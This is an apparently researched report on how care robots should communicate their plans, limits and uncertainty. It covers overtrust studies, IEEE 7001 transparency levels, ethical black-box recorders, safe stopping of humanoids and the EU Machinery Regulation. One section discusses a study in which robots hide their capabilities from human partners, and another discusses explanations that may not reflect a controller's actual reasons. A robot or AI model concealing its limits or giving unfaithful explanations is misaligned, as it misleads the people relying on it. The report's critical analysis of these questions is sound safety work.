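| 12:06 | Stops because a blanket covers the tray | "I can't see if the tray is clear. Please move the blanket." | Perceiving, operational, speech |
| 12:07 | Lowers the bowl once she has moved the blanket | Before the arm moves: "I'm putting the bowl on your tray. Say stop if you want me to wait." | Projecting, operational, speech |
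| 12:08 | Backs away | "The soup is on the tray. I can't tell how hot it is now." | Perceiving, operational, speech |

The robot says nothing to her during its four minutes in the kitchen. It may change its grip on the pan a dozen times, but none of those changes affects what she should do.

Li and colleagues' advice about familiar tasks implies that after a week of lunches, the robot could shorten its 12:00 sentence to "Soup now?" It should keep the 12:07 sentence because, however well she knows the routine, she still needs to know when a hot bowl is about to pass over her lap.

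### The case for an opaque robot

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) argue in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that a team sometimes does better when the robot hides what it can do. In their model, a person and a robot share one reward, such as the height of a tower they are building. The robot is one of several types, such as a "capable" robot that can reach any block or a "confused" one that can reach only the nearest. The person knows how common each type is but not which one they are working with, and updates their belief after each of the robot's actions.

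Sagheb and colleagues call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type it is. To find the best behaviour, they calculate the value of each situation:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θᵢ) · V(sᵢ′, bᵢ′)

Here s is the state of the task, b is the person's belief, and r(s) is the immediate reward. The sum runs over the robot types θᵢ, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. sᵢ′ and bᵢ′ are the state and belief that would follow with type θᵢ, and the maximum is over the actions open to the person and to each type of robot. The value of an action therefore depends on how it affects both the task and the person's belief about the robot.

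In the simplest example, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. A block at 0 is worth 1 point and a block at 2 is worth 2 points. They start at 0.6 and have five moves. In each move, the person can shift their shared position by 0.2 in either direction. The robot shifts it by 0.1, in either direction if it is capable but only towards 0 if it is confused. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. Under the best policy, both types of robot head for the nearer block, which guarantees 1 point, so the person never finds out which type the robot was.

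This result depends on the person learning slowly. Suppose a single move were enough to reveal the robot's type, and the person began by moving towards the far block. With a capable robot, the pair would reach 0.9 and could cover the remaining 1.1 in four moves of 0.3. With a confused robot, they would be at 0.7 and still have time to turn back. The expected reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so revealing the type would be better than hiding it. But people in the model change their minds gradually. In a similar example, someone who had worked with a capable robot was only 40% sure at the end that it was capable.

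Simulations showed the same pattern. Opacity was the best policy in more situations when the interaction was short or the simulated person learned slowly. With only a few moves, opacity could be best even when the person learned as fast as possible.

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the idea on people. Thirty online participants shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time and scored significantly higher overall with the opaque partner. In a laboratory, 13 people each built eight towers with a robot arm, taking turns to add blocks. They also scored significantly higher with the opaque robot, although they identified the robot's type correctly 48% of the time when it was opaque, about what guessing would give, and 75% of the time when it was transparent. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

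### What the team's score leaves out

The scoring of the towers favoured a consistent robot. The team gained 0.5 points when both partners chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, but a taller block added only 0.1. The opaque robot picked the same block whatever its ability, which hid that ability but made its next move easy to anticipate. Sagheb and colleagues think this consistency may have helped people coordinate with it.

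The experiment therefore does not justify hiding a robot's next move. *Should robots display what they hear?* describes a similar contrast in research on a medical robot. People felt more comfortable with the robot and trusted it more when it announced actions such as "I am going to come closer now", but later work suggested that revealing its real capabilities could hinder the interaction.

The score also has no term for injury. Suppose a team averages 0.8 points per handover with an opaque robot and 0.7 with a transparent one. One handover in 100 ends in a scald if people don't know that the robot has a weak grip, and one in 500 if they do. If a scald counts as a loss of 50 points, the opaque robot scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the transparent one 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a rare injury can outweigh a small gain in efficiency.

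Adding another term would not solve the problem of consent. A man who doesn't know that a robot has difficulty lifting someone of his weight has not agreed to that risk, even if the lift goes smoothly. He also doesn't know when to reach for the handrail.

In the model, the robot can reveal its type only through its actions in the task, so it must use a move each time it teaches the person something about itself. A care robot could instead say "I can't lift a full pan" before it starts, without moving. The argument still supports the narrower point that the arm should not take a detour to demonstrate its abilities during a two-second handover. Sagheb and colleagues had factory work in mind, and they expect that people would have been more cautious in a real car.

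### Following a robot that has already failed

Hiding a robot's limits is especially risky because people may follow it even after seeing it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a staged fire. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each participant to a conference room. With some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit participants had come in through.

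*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech, 2016) reports that all 26 people in its main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. In the wider study, some participants followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. A few went towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations other than overtrust that the researchers considered: participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Most were college students, so the experiment doesn't show how often patients or care-home residents would follow a robot in the same way. Only errors during the emergency itself discouraged participants from following the robot. A warning about a robot's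 limits may therefore work best just before the person has to rely on it.

### Whether explanations improve reliance

The aim is calibration, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines as trust and reliance that match what a system can do in the current conditions. Many studies measure only whether trust increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, found that explanations and legible behaviour increased people's trust in and acceptance of a robot, but the study used still pictures, so participants had no chance to rely on the robot wrongly.

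In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people in virtual reality to cross a road in front of a driverless car. A screen on the car showed its confidence that it had detected a pedestrian, either 90% or 20%. People understood this display better than uneven braking, and it raised their trust and sense of safety. But the car always stopped, even at 20%, so the experiment could not show whether the number helped people avoid a car that would have hit them.

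In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a video in which a home healthcare robot says it is time for the user's four o'clock medicine, which the user remembers being due at five. In one version the robot only repeats the time, and in the other it explains itself and gives details from its records.

The explanation changed what people thought had gone wrong. With it, 22% blamed the user, compared with 50% without it, and 35% thought someone else had changed the robot's information, compared with 5%. It had much less effect on what people said they would do. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% of people given the explanation followed the robot, compared with 73% of those not given it, and the difference was not significant.

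Wang and colleagues interpret this as overtrust in the robot, but participants could not know which time was right, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. Better evidence of overtrust is that 46% of those who blamed the robot, and 34% of those who suspected that someone had altered its information, would still have taken the medicine when the robot told them to. For a drug with a strict dosing interval, the robot should stop recommending a time and tell the user to check with a pharmacist.

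Research on AI advice gives similar reasons for caution. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but did not help them reject wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In a neuroradiology study, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when it was wrong.

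According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations improve decisions more when they show where and why a system might fail, and people rely less on bad advice if they have to engage with the explanation before deciding. A robot could encourage this engagement by asking "What time does the label on the box say?" instead of "Shall I give you your tablets now?"

Reporting confidence accurately can also help. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), engineers and scientists labelled pictures with two image classifiers, each right 80% of the time. For each picture, the classifier indicated whether it needed help. One based this on the probability it assigned to its own answer, which is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The other used a second network trained to recognise the classifier's mistakes.

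In the first round, with eight people, the better self-assessment halved the errors people let through, from 4.75 to 2.37 in 50 pictures. People also took over less often when the classifier didn't need help, 4.1 times instead of 9.4. A second round with eight others gave similar results. All 16 had experience with AI and could see each picture clearly for themselves, so the task was much easier than judging whether a robot has a firm grip on a bowl.

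None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people get used to a robot. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the most worrying case is a person who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers, and that single-session studies cannot detect this. Trust doesn't always grow with success, either. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a series of trials without errors and rose after the robot's cues had failed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people were quicker to correct a highly competent robot than an incompetent one, perhaps because they expected more of it. Designers therefore can't assume that experience will make people either complacent or wary.

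### Unsure, unable and too many warnings

A robot that says "I'm taking the mug to the sink" describes its plan truthfully but doesn't tell the listener how likely it is to drop the mug. Suppose it has to clear eight dry mugs and two wet ones, and it drops 5% of dry mugs and 60% of wet ones, or 16% overall. Someone who knows only the overall rate may let it carry all ten, and it will drop 1.6 on average. If the robot says "I often drop wet mugs", that person can carry the two wet ones, and the robot will drop only 0.4 on average.

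In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an online study using real results from robots with learned controllers. They analysed responses from 101 people without robotics training, who saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of failures, such as a warning that the robot might reach for something other than the bottle of green tea.

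People's trust rose with the success rate, as it should. Each kind of information also made people feel better informed. Success rates did so more than failure descriptions, though participants also valued the descriptions highly. But people who feel informed may still not know when to step in. The figures that participants took for the robot's own estimates were measured results, so they were more accurate than a real robot's estimates might be. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI systems' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and can mislead users.

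A robot that is unsure needs different help from one that is unable to do something. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a robot may be physically capable of a task but uncertain about an object or about what to do. If a robot can't tell which mug is the patient's, she can point to it, but if the mug is too heavy for the robot, someone else has to carry it. If the robot says only "I'm having trouble", she can't tell which kind of help it needs. On the street, according to *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), robots don't show their uncertainty, so passers-by who could help don't know that help is needed.

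A robot can also show uncertainty by moving hesitantly, but people may misread the movement. Luo and colleagues' car signalled low confidence by braking sharply, speeding up again from 2 to 7 m/s and then stopping. Participants found such movements ambiguous, and accelerating towards a pedestrian is dangerous. A care robot with low confidence should slow down or stop, and use words or a light to explain why.

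If a robot expresses doubt too often, people will stop paying attention. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites a study in which hedged answers made people accept less advice without making their decisions more accurate. The damage from false alarms can be worked out for an invented robot that carries 1,000 hot drinks, 20 of which will spill unless someone steps in:

| Warning setting | Warnings | Real hazards among them | Warnings people act on | Spills prevented |
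|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 200 | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Strict | 30 | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |

The strict setting misses a quarter of the hazards but prevents more spills, because people still take its warnings seriously. The reaction rates are guesses, and a designer would have to measure them. Five drinks would spill without any warning, and the user may have learned to assume she is safe when the robot is silent. A lid on the cup would protect her from those spills as well.

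### Choosing what to say

The evidence favours a simple test: a robot should communicate something if it would change what the person ought to do, and early enough for them to do it. Applied to a home robot, this gives a rough order:

- *Before anyone uses the robot alone,* they learn where it fails, preferably by seeing it happen. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* calls this "capability onboarding".
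- *Before each movement close to someone's body,* the robot says what it will do and how to stop it. If the person is distracted, as some of the hallway walkers were, it also starts early and leaves room.
- *During the movement,* it stays quiet unless the plan changes or it loses track of something that matters.
- *When it is unsure or unable,* it stops and asks for the specific help it needs.
- *Everything else,* including percentages and the reasons for small corrections, waits until someone asks.

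The evidence for parts of this rule is thin. Support for describing failures comes mostly from studies of advice on screens and from people's ratings of robot videos, and support for accurate self-assessment comes from 16 specialists labelling pictures. None of these studies compared a selective robot with a talkative one over months in people's homes, so nobody can say how many messages a day are too many, or whether the answer differs for someone with dementia.

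The rule also assumes the robot can detect its limits. Warmsley and colleagues say no known method guarantees this in unfamiliar situations. A robot that incorrectly classifies its grip as secure will carry the soup across the room without warning anyone.

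## How transparency lets people stop, question and investigate a robot

If a robot doesn't detect that its grip on a bowl of soup is loose, a person may still be able to limit the harm. She can refuse the soup before the robot sets off, stop the robot on the way, or find out afterwards why the soup spilled. She needs different information for each, and she may have a minute to refuse, a second to stop the robot, or several weeks to investigate.

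| When | What the robot must provide | What people can do | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Its next action, its goal, its known limits and a way to refuse | Veto or change the action | As long as the robot waits |
| During | Its current state and what a stop command will do | Stop or correct it | Often a second or two |
| Afterwards | An explanation and a time-stamped record | Repair it and establish who was responsible | Until the recorder overwrites the data |

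*A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) distinguishes "prospective" transparency, which informs users upfront, from "retrospective" transparency, which explains an action after the fact. People also need information while the robot is moving, when they have the least time to use it.

Suppose a feeding arm starts 60 cm from a patient's face and moves at 0.3 m/s, reaching her in 2 seconds. She takes 0.8 seconds to notice that the spoon holds the wrong food and 0.7 seconds to say "stop". The robot then needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the word and 0.3 seconds to brake, for a total of 2.2 seconds, which is too late. If the robot names the food and pauses for 3 seconds before moving, there are 5 seconds for her to respond and the robot to stop.

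Those pauses would add two minutes to a meal of 40 spoonfuls, and she might find them tiresome. The robot could instead hold the spoon still at a distance until she opens her mouth. Either way, she has a real veto only if the robot does not treat silence as consent.

Once a robot's arm is moving, a long explanation is useless to the user. She needs to see at a glance whether the arm is moving, holding or waiting, and the robot has to confirm that it has received her command. If she says "stop" and the arm takes a moment to brake, she may think the robot did not receive the command and grab the arm.

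### When stopping is dangerous

On a conventional industrial robot, the red button cuts the power and the machine stops. A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so pressing the same button would probably make it fall. Aaron Prather, who chairs a study group on humanoids at the engineering organisation IEEE, says in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that cutting the power can be riskier than letting the robot carry on. The article describes the danger of ending up under a 1.80 m, 65 kg machine.

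Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, wants the robot to slow down gently when a person comes too close. The company's technology chief, quoted in t3n, says the robot needs time to reach a safe state. It might put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. A robot that keeps moving after someone presses the stop button may seem to be ignoring the command, so it should announce what it is doing.

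*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory installation in which the humanoid comes to a controlled standing halt with its power on. The paper tentatively compares this to a category 1 stop, as opposed to a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately. A firm classification would require tests of how the robot behaves internally as it stops.

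Even a controlled halt does not always work, because a robot that is running, turning sharply or in mid-air may be unable to recover its balance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the term "safe-stoppable envelope" for the set of states from which the robot's fallback software can reliably bring it to a stable position. Outside that envelope, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026).

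That paper's stopping method succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states in a simulation of the Unitree G1 humanoid. It failed from the other 3.6%, about 6,500 states, and a simulation cannot show how often it would fail on a wet bathroom floor. A carer can't see whether the robot can currently stop. The robot should therefore avoid states from which it can't stop whenever someone is close enough for it to fall on.

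Any robot holding a patient can be dangerous when it stops. If its joints go limp when the power fails, it drops the patient. If they lock, the patient is left hanging in the air, and a nurse may be unable to free her. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a similar problem, in which a powered frame worn on the arms froze while the wearer was lifting a box. He could not raise his hands to protect his face, and the paramedic could not move his injured arm.

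Advance notice matters more when stopping takes time or carries its own risk. Suppose a robot raises a woman 40 cm from her bed at 4 cm per second. If she says "no" before the lift, she stays on the bed, but if she says "stop" at the top, the robot can either leave her hanging or take another 10 seconds to lower her. The robot should therefore tell her before it starts, "If you say stop, I'll lower you back onto the bed." That is also the best time for a nurse to notice that a drip line has caught under the woman's arm.

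### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. Winfield and colleagues describe the draft, and IEEE (2022) published the final standard on 4 March 2022. Its stated principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. According to the published scope, the standard covers care robots and systems that use machine learning, and it does not specify how designers should achieve the levels.

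The draft divides the people who need information into five groups:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. For robots, the draft's scales for users and investigators look like this:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the situation around the robot that investigators can play back |
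| 2 | An interactive version or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The top level for users seems to have changed after the draft. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises it as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. The other details here come from the draft, and the final wording may differ.

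The two question functions are useful at different times. A man who asks "What would you do if I fell down?" may learn that the robot would phone his daughter, who is abroad this week, and can then choose another contact in advance. He can ask "Why did you just do that?" after the robot has acted, for example when it has turned back halfway to the kitchen. Neither question helps him when the robot's arm is two seconds from reaching him.

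A robot can comply with the draft without being very transparent, because it only has to reach level 1 for a single group. A care robot could comply by coming with a manual. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want it to list the level for each group. The levels for users, unlike those for investigators, don't build on one another, so a robot that answers "why" questions may have no manual.

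### A cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes

Winfield and colleagues show how a designer might choose levels with an invented company, nextVac, that wants to adapt its household vacuum robots for hospitals, clinics and care homes. After talking to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, nextVac specifies:

- *For users,* levels 1 and 2: a full manual and an interactive online guide.
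- *For the public,* levels 1 and 2: an obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores.
- *For certifiers,* level 3: safety certification, a description of how the company tested the robot, and a simulation of it.
- *For investigators,* level 3: a log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data.
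- *For lawyers,* level 4: a quality-management certificate, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete records of all three.

The company also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It omits both question functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which its lights and sounds can indicate. It omits logged reasons because the robot does not learn.

The second decision is easier to defend than the first. In tests by Schreiter and colleagues, museum visitors often misunderstood a robot's lights. A care-home resident who finds a vacuum robot blocking her door at night won't have read the online guide. A button that makes the robot say "I'm waiting for the lift" would help her more. The specification would also need to change if nextVac added a learned controller, because a log of decisions would no longer be enough to show why the robot made them.

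### Whether the answer is the real reason

A robot can have a "why" function that gives false answers. The draft's definition of transparency requires honesty, but a robot meets each level if the required feature is demonstrably present. Winikoff and colleagues therefore want assessors to ask how reliable a system's explanations are and what makes them reliable.

They suggest testing this with pairs of situations. Suppose a robot stops at a patient's door on Monday but enters on Tuesday, with a nurse standing in the corridor both times. If it explains Monday's stop by saying "There was a nurse in the corridor", it has left out whatever made it act differently on Tuesday.

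They also applied their scoresheet to six systems. ChatGPT could give many kinds of explanation for its travel recommendations, but no information was available on whether those were its actual reasons. The planner in a service robot that could bring coffee kept a reliable log of what it did and why, but only the robot's developers could get an answer from the log, and they had to do it by hand. A patient who wants to know why her coffee is late needs both a reliable log and software that can turn it into a sentence.

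### What an ethical black box records

Investigators need more detail than a spoken answer provides. Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box" modelled on aircraft flight recorders. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed research questions about such a recorder: what it must store, how often and for how long, and how to keep the data private.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a recorder for a Pepper robot should store data including camera images, sound, speech, touches on the screen, the movements the software ordered and the positions the joints reached, as well as the robot's battery level, internet connection, location and high-level decisions. Ideally, the recorder would keep both the original sound of a spoken command and the text that the speech software produced from it. An investigator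 could then discover that a patient had said "stop" but the software had recognised a different word.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard. Every record has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a number that helps detect damaged data. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. The draft suggests storing motor and short-range sensor values about every 2 seconds, a camera image every 10 seconds, and each command when someone gives it.

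Those intervals suit a slow wheeled robot better than an arm beside a bed. At 0.25 m/s, an arm travels half a metre in 2 seconds, so it could hit someone and move away between two records. The draft also requires only the robot's clock time and the checksum in the operational records. The other fields, including motor positions, commands and decisions, are optional, so a manufacturer could use the right format and still leave investigators with almost no information.

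Overwriting also limits how long people have to start an investigation. If a robot saves one record every 2 seconds and can store 43,200 records, each record is overwritten after 24 hours. If a resident falls on Friday evening and her family asks about it on Sunday, the records of the fall have already been overwritten. The robot should lock its records when it detects a possible accident, and carers need a button that does the same because the robot may not detect the fall.

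### A staged accident and its investigation

In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and their colleagues tested the recorder in the staged exoskeleton accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The exoskeleton's maker had designed it for rehabilitation, but the scenario was set in a warehouse. Volunteers acted out an argument in which a worker called Mike fell and blamed Paul, who was wearing the exoskeleton. Paul then went on lifting boxes alone until one fell on him. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier online exercise in which participants played witnesses to an incident where someone was harmed near a robot.

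Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the log. The recorder was meant to store 12 values a second. Six covered the electrical activity of Paul's arm muscles and the software's responses to it, and the other six covered the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. Because of a fault that day, the log lacked the muscle readings.

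The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement from the exoskeleton during the argument, which suggested that he might not have, but they had little confidence in this without the muscle readings. They were much more certain that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all the values had dropped to zero when Paul fell.

The investigators were right that the power had failed, since the script called for cutting it. Winfield and colleagues call the recorded zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" but acknowledge that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" log entry to confirm that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators' recommendations included a design that cannot freeze under load when the power fails and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

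The investigators found the log hard to understand and wanted software to plot or replay it, which level 5 of the draft standard requires. In retrospect, they would have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. They also saw a danger in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

This was one accident with two investigators, and nobody investigated it without the log for comparison. It shows that a recorder can help establish what happened, but not how often it would help or how much it would add to good interviews. A real investigation would also take weeks or months and include an expert on the machine.

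A log helps only if investigators can obtain it. After the accident in Xiangyang, the injured girl's mother said her family had asked for the robot's logs and received none. In aviation, as Winfield and colleagues explain, separate bodies investigate accidents, and the information they collect may be used only to improve safety, not to punish people. This makes it easier for staff to speak openly. The IEEE draft also lists lawyers among the people who need information, so an owner of care robots would have to decide in advance which records may be used for which purpose.

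### What a log leaves out and what it exposes

The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. To help explain why, the draft standard for the ethical black box allows a short text, such as "obstacle detected", to be logged with a decision. If a robot follows explicit rules, this text can be the actual reason. But a learned controller may produce text that does not reflect how it chose a movement, as the experiments on written reasoning showed. Storing that text with a time and a checksum would make it look more reliable than it is.

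Investigators could learn more by rerunning the controller on the same inputs and changing one thing at a time, such as moving the glasses away from the cup. Winikoff and colleagues recommend this kind of test for checking explanations. The test requires the exact version of the software and the images the controller used. If a controller processes ten images a second and the recorder keeps one every ten seconds, the recorder misses 99% of them.

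Keeping all the images would intrude on people's privacy. A robot that washes a patient would store pictures of her naked, and its microphone would record what she tells her visitors. The draft standard for the recorder has fields for pictures and sound but no rules about who may open them. The invented vacuum robot avoids the problem by storing no personal data. A feeding robot can't easily do that, because an investigator may need to know whether the patient turned her head.

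A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed recordings for a few minutes and save them only after a possible accident. For longer periods, the robot could store the positions of its arm and of the patient's joints instead of pictures. These positions would show that the patient turned her head but would not show her expression, so an investigator might miss that she was in pain.

Explanations can also reveal private information. Winfield and colleagues note that a toy robot's explanations might disclose personal details about the child who owns it. In a care home, a visitor might ask a robot why it went into a resident's bathroom and learn that she is incontinent. The robot should tell visitors only what they need to know to stay safe, such as "I'm working in here, please wait outside", and keep the fuller answer for the resident and her carers.

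### When the user cannot supervise

Transparency helps only if someone notices the information and can act on it. Winfield and colleagues invented a case to show how this can fail. Rose, an older woman with limited mobility and a worsening memory, falls in her kitchen while reaching for a high cupboard. Her assistance robot should call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor.

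The robot's log shows that it had repeatedly lost its connection to the flat's central hub, which it needed to detect falls. The robot had said this aloud and asked for help, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. Regular cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors as well. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because it used the same hub.

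The robot disclosed its fault to Rose, who could not have repaired the connection even if she had understood the message. The fictional investigators recommend a backup connection through which the robot can alert a maintenance engineer. That would be more useful than giving Rose a clearer message.

Giving a user like Rose a stop button can also shift the blame to her. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which people are blamed for accidents they did not fully control. If a patient with dementia doesn't press stop, that doesn't show she agreed to the movement. The robot needs limits that don't depend on her, and someone else has to approve actions she can't judge.

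A remote supervisor can take on some of this work, but only for a limited number of robots. If 20 robots each ask for help three times an hour and each request takes two minutes, they create two hours of work every hour. Even with 10 robots, the supervisor would have no time left to watch for problems that the robots had not detected. A robot that gets no answer has to be able to wait safely, so it should ask before it lifts the patient from the bed.

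## What law and standards require, and how understanding can be tested

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require some robots to communicate their planned actions to the people who operate them. The regulation does not specify how a maker can show that those people have understood.

### The duty to communicate planned actions

The duty is in section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, which lists the health and safety requirements for machinery. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. "Where relevant", the maker must adapt such a machine to respond appropriately to people, for instance through words or gestures, and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. The regulation gives "what it is going to do and why" as an example of what to communicate, so a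 light that shows only the next turn would leave out the reason for it.

Section 1.1.6 covers ergonomics and aims generally to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. Point (g) is one of seven principles in it that makers must take into account. Being placed there weakens point (g) a little, because a maker could argue that the duty exists to spare an operator stress, not to keep a patient's hand out of the gripper's path.

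The words "where relevant" mean that the maker first decides whether the duty applies. Under the annex's general principles, a requirement applies only if the corresponding hazard exists when people use the machine as the maker foresees, or in foreseeable abnormal situations, and the maker's risk assessment has to establish this. The maker could easily call the duty irrelevant for a robot that works alone behind a locked door. That would be hard to do for the bedside arm, because a patient who doesn't know where the arm is going could reach into its path.

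The requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet one fully, the machine must come as close as possible. This could matter for learned controllers, because a maker could reasonably claim that nobody yet knows how to get an accurate explanation of why the robot acts from such a controller. The argument is much weaker for telling people what the robot is doing, since a robot can at least announce that its arm is about to move.

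The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning in a patient's home clearly qualifies. A robot whose maker trained its controller in advance and then froze it is a harder case. A robot that follows fixed rules probably doesn't qualify, even if its behavior is hard to understand. A visitor in a corridor could not tell these three robots apart and needs the same warning from each.

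### Who counts as an operator

An operator is anyone "installing, operating, adjusting, maintaining, cleaning, repairing or moving" the machine. The annex has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. Around a care robot, the two terms divide people in an awkward way:

- A nurse who sends the arm for a cup is an operator.
- A man who steers a feeding arm with a joystick is also an operator, although he is the one it feeds.
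- A patient who asks the robot for water is arguably operating it, since her request starts the movement.
- A woman whom the robot lifts on a nurse's command operates nothing, so she is only an exposed person.
- A visitor is an exposed person while sitting within the arm's reach, and has no special status otherwise.

Point (g) requires the machine to respond to "people" but to communicate its plans only to "operators". The drafters seem to have chosen the narrower word on purpose. On a plain reading, the robot must tell the nurse about the lift but need not tell the woman it is lifting. No court has ruled on this, because the duty does not apply yet.

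The recitals offer only limited support for a wider reading, because they explain the law's purpose without creating duties, and the binding text contains a definition. They state that makers should allow for consumers' lack of knowledge and experience. European Union lawmakers extended this to machines that normally provide a service to a consumer, and lifting a patient could count as such a service.

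Other requirements protect people who aren't operators. Section 1.3.7 requires makers to prevent dangerous contact, and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in ways suited to spaces that people and machines share. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger someone, the machine must give an easily noticed, unambiguous sound or light signal. A maker who assesses the risks honestly will therefore often have to inform patients and visitors anyway. That information counts as a way to reduce remaining risk, so it comes last in the required order of safety measures.

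### Information that people can take in

The regulation sets no test for "comprehensible", but nearby requirements help clarify its meaning. Makers must adapt the interface to the foreseeable characteristics of the operators, which for a feeding arm could include a tremor or poor sight. They must also avoid making operators concentrate for long periods to monitor the machine. Section 1.7.1.1 requires the information needed to control the machine to be unambiguous, easy to understand and not so extensive that it overloads the operator.

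A maker therefore can't comply by having the robot narrate everything. It would be hard to defend spoken percentages that keep changing while someone steers, like those that distracted the joystick users studied by Belsare and colleagues, or a display that a nurse has to watch all afternoon. The regulation doesn't specify how many messages or words cause overload, so the maker has to test for this too.

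### Records for the authorities

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine reaches the market. The log must cover five years after each upload. In self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems, the control system must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

If a resident falls and her family asks about it three months later, the record should still exist. However, both records are kept only to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. This section does not give an injured person the right to see them, although laws on product liability or personal data may.

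The decision record also covers only safety functions. It should include a safety system's decision to stop the arm just before it touches a patient's face. But if the arm delivers a drink to a patient who has to fast, every safety system may have worked correctly, and the record may contain nothing about why the robot brought the drink. An investigator would need something closer to the ethical black box that Winfield and Jirotka proposed.

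### Dates, amendments and exempt robots

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Member states may not block the sale of robots that entered the market under that directive before 20 January 2027. Hospitals will therefore have older robots alongside newer ones for years, and only the newer ones will have been required to communicate their planned actions.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how machinery law relates to the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as transparency, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety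 body, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Regulation 2026/1744 did not change section 1.1.6(g) or the January date.

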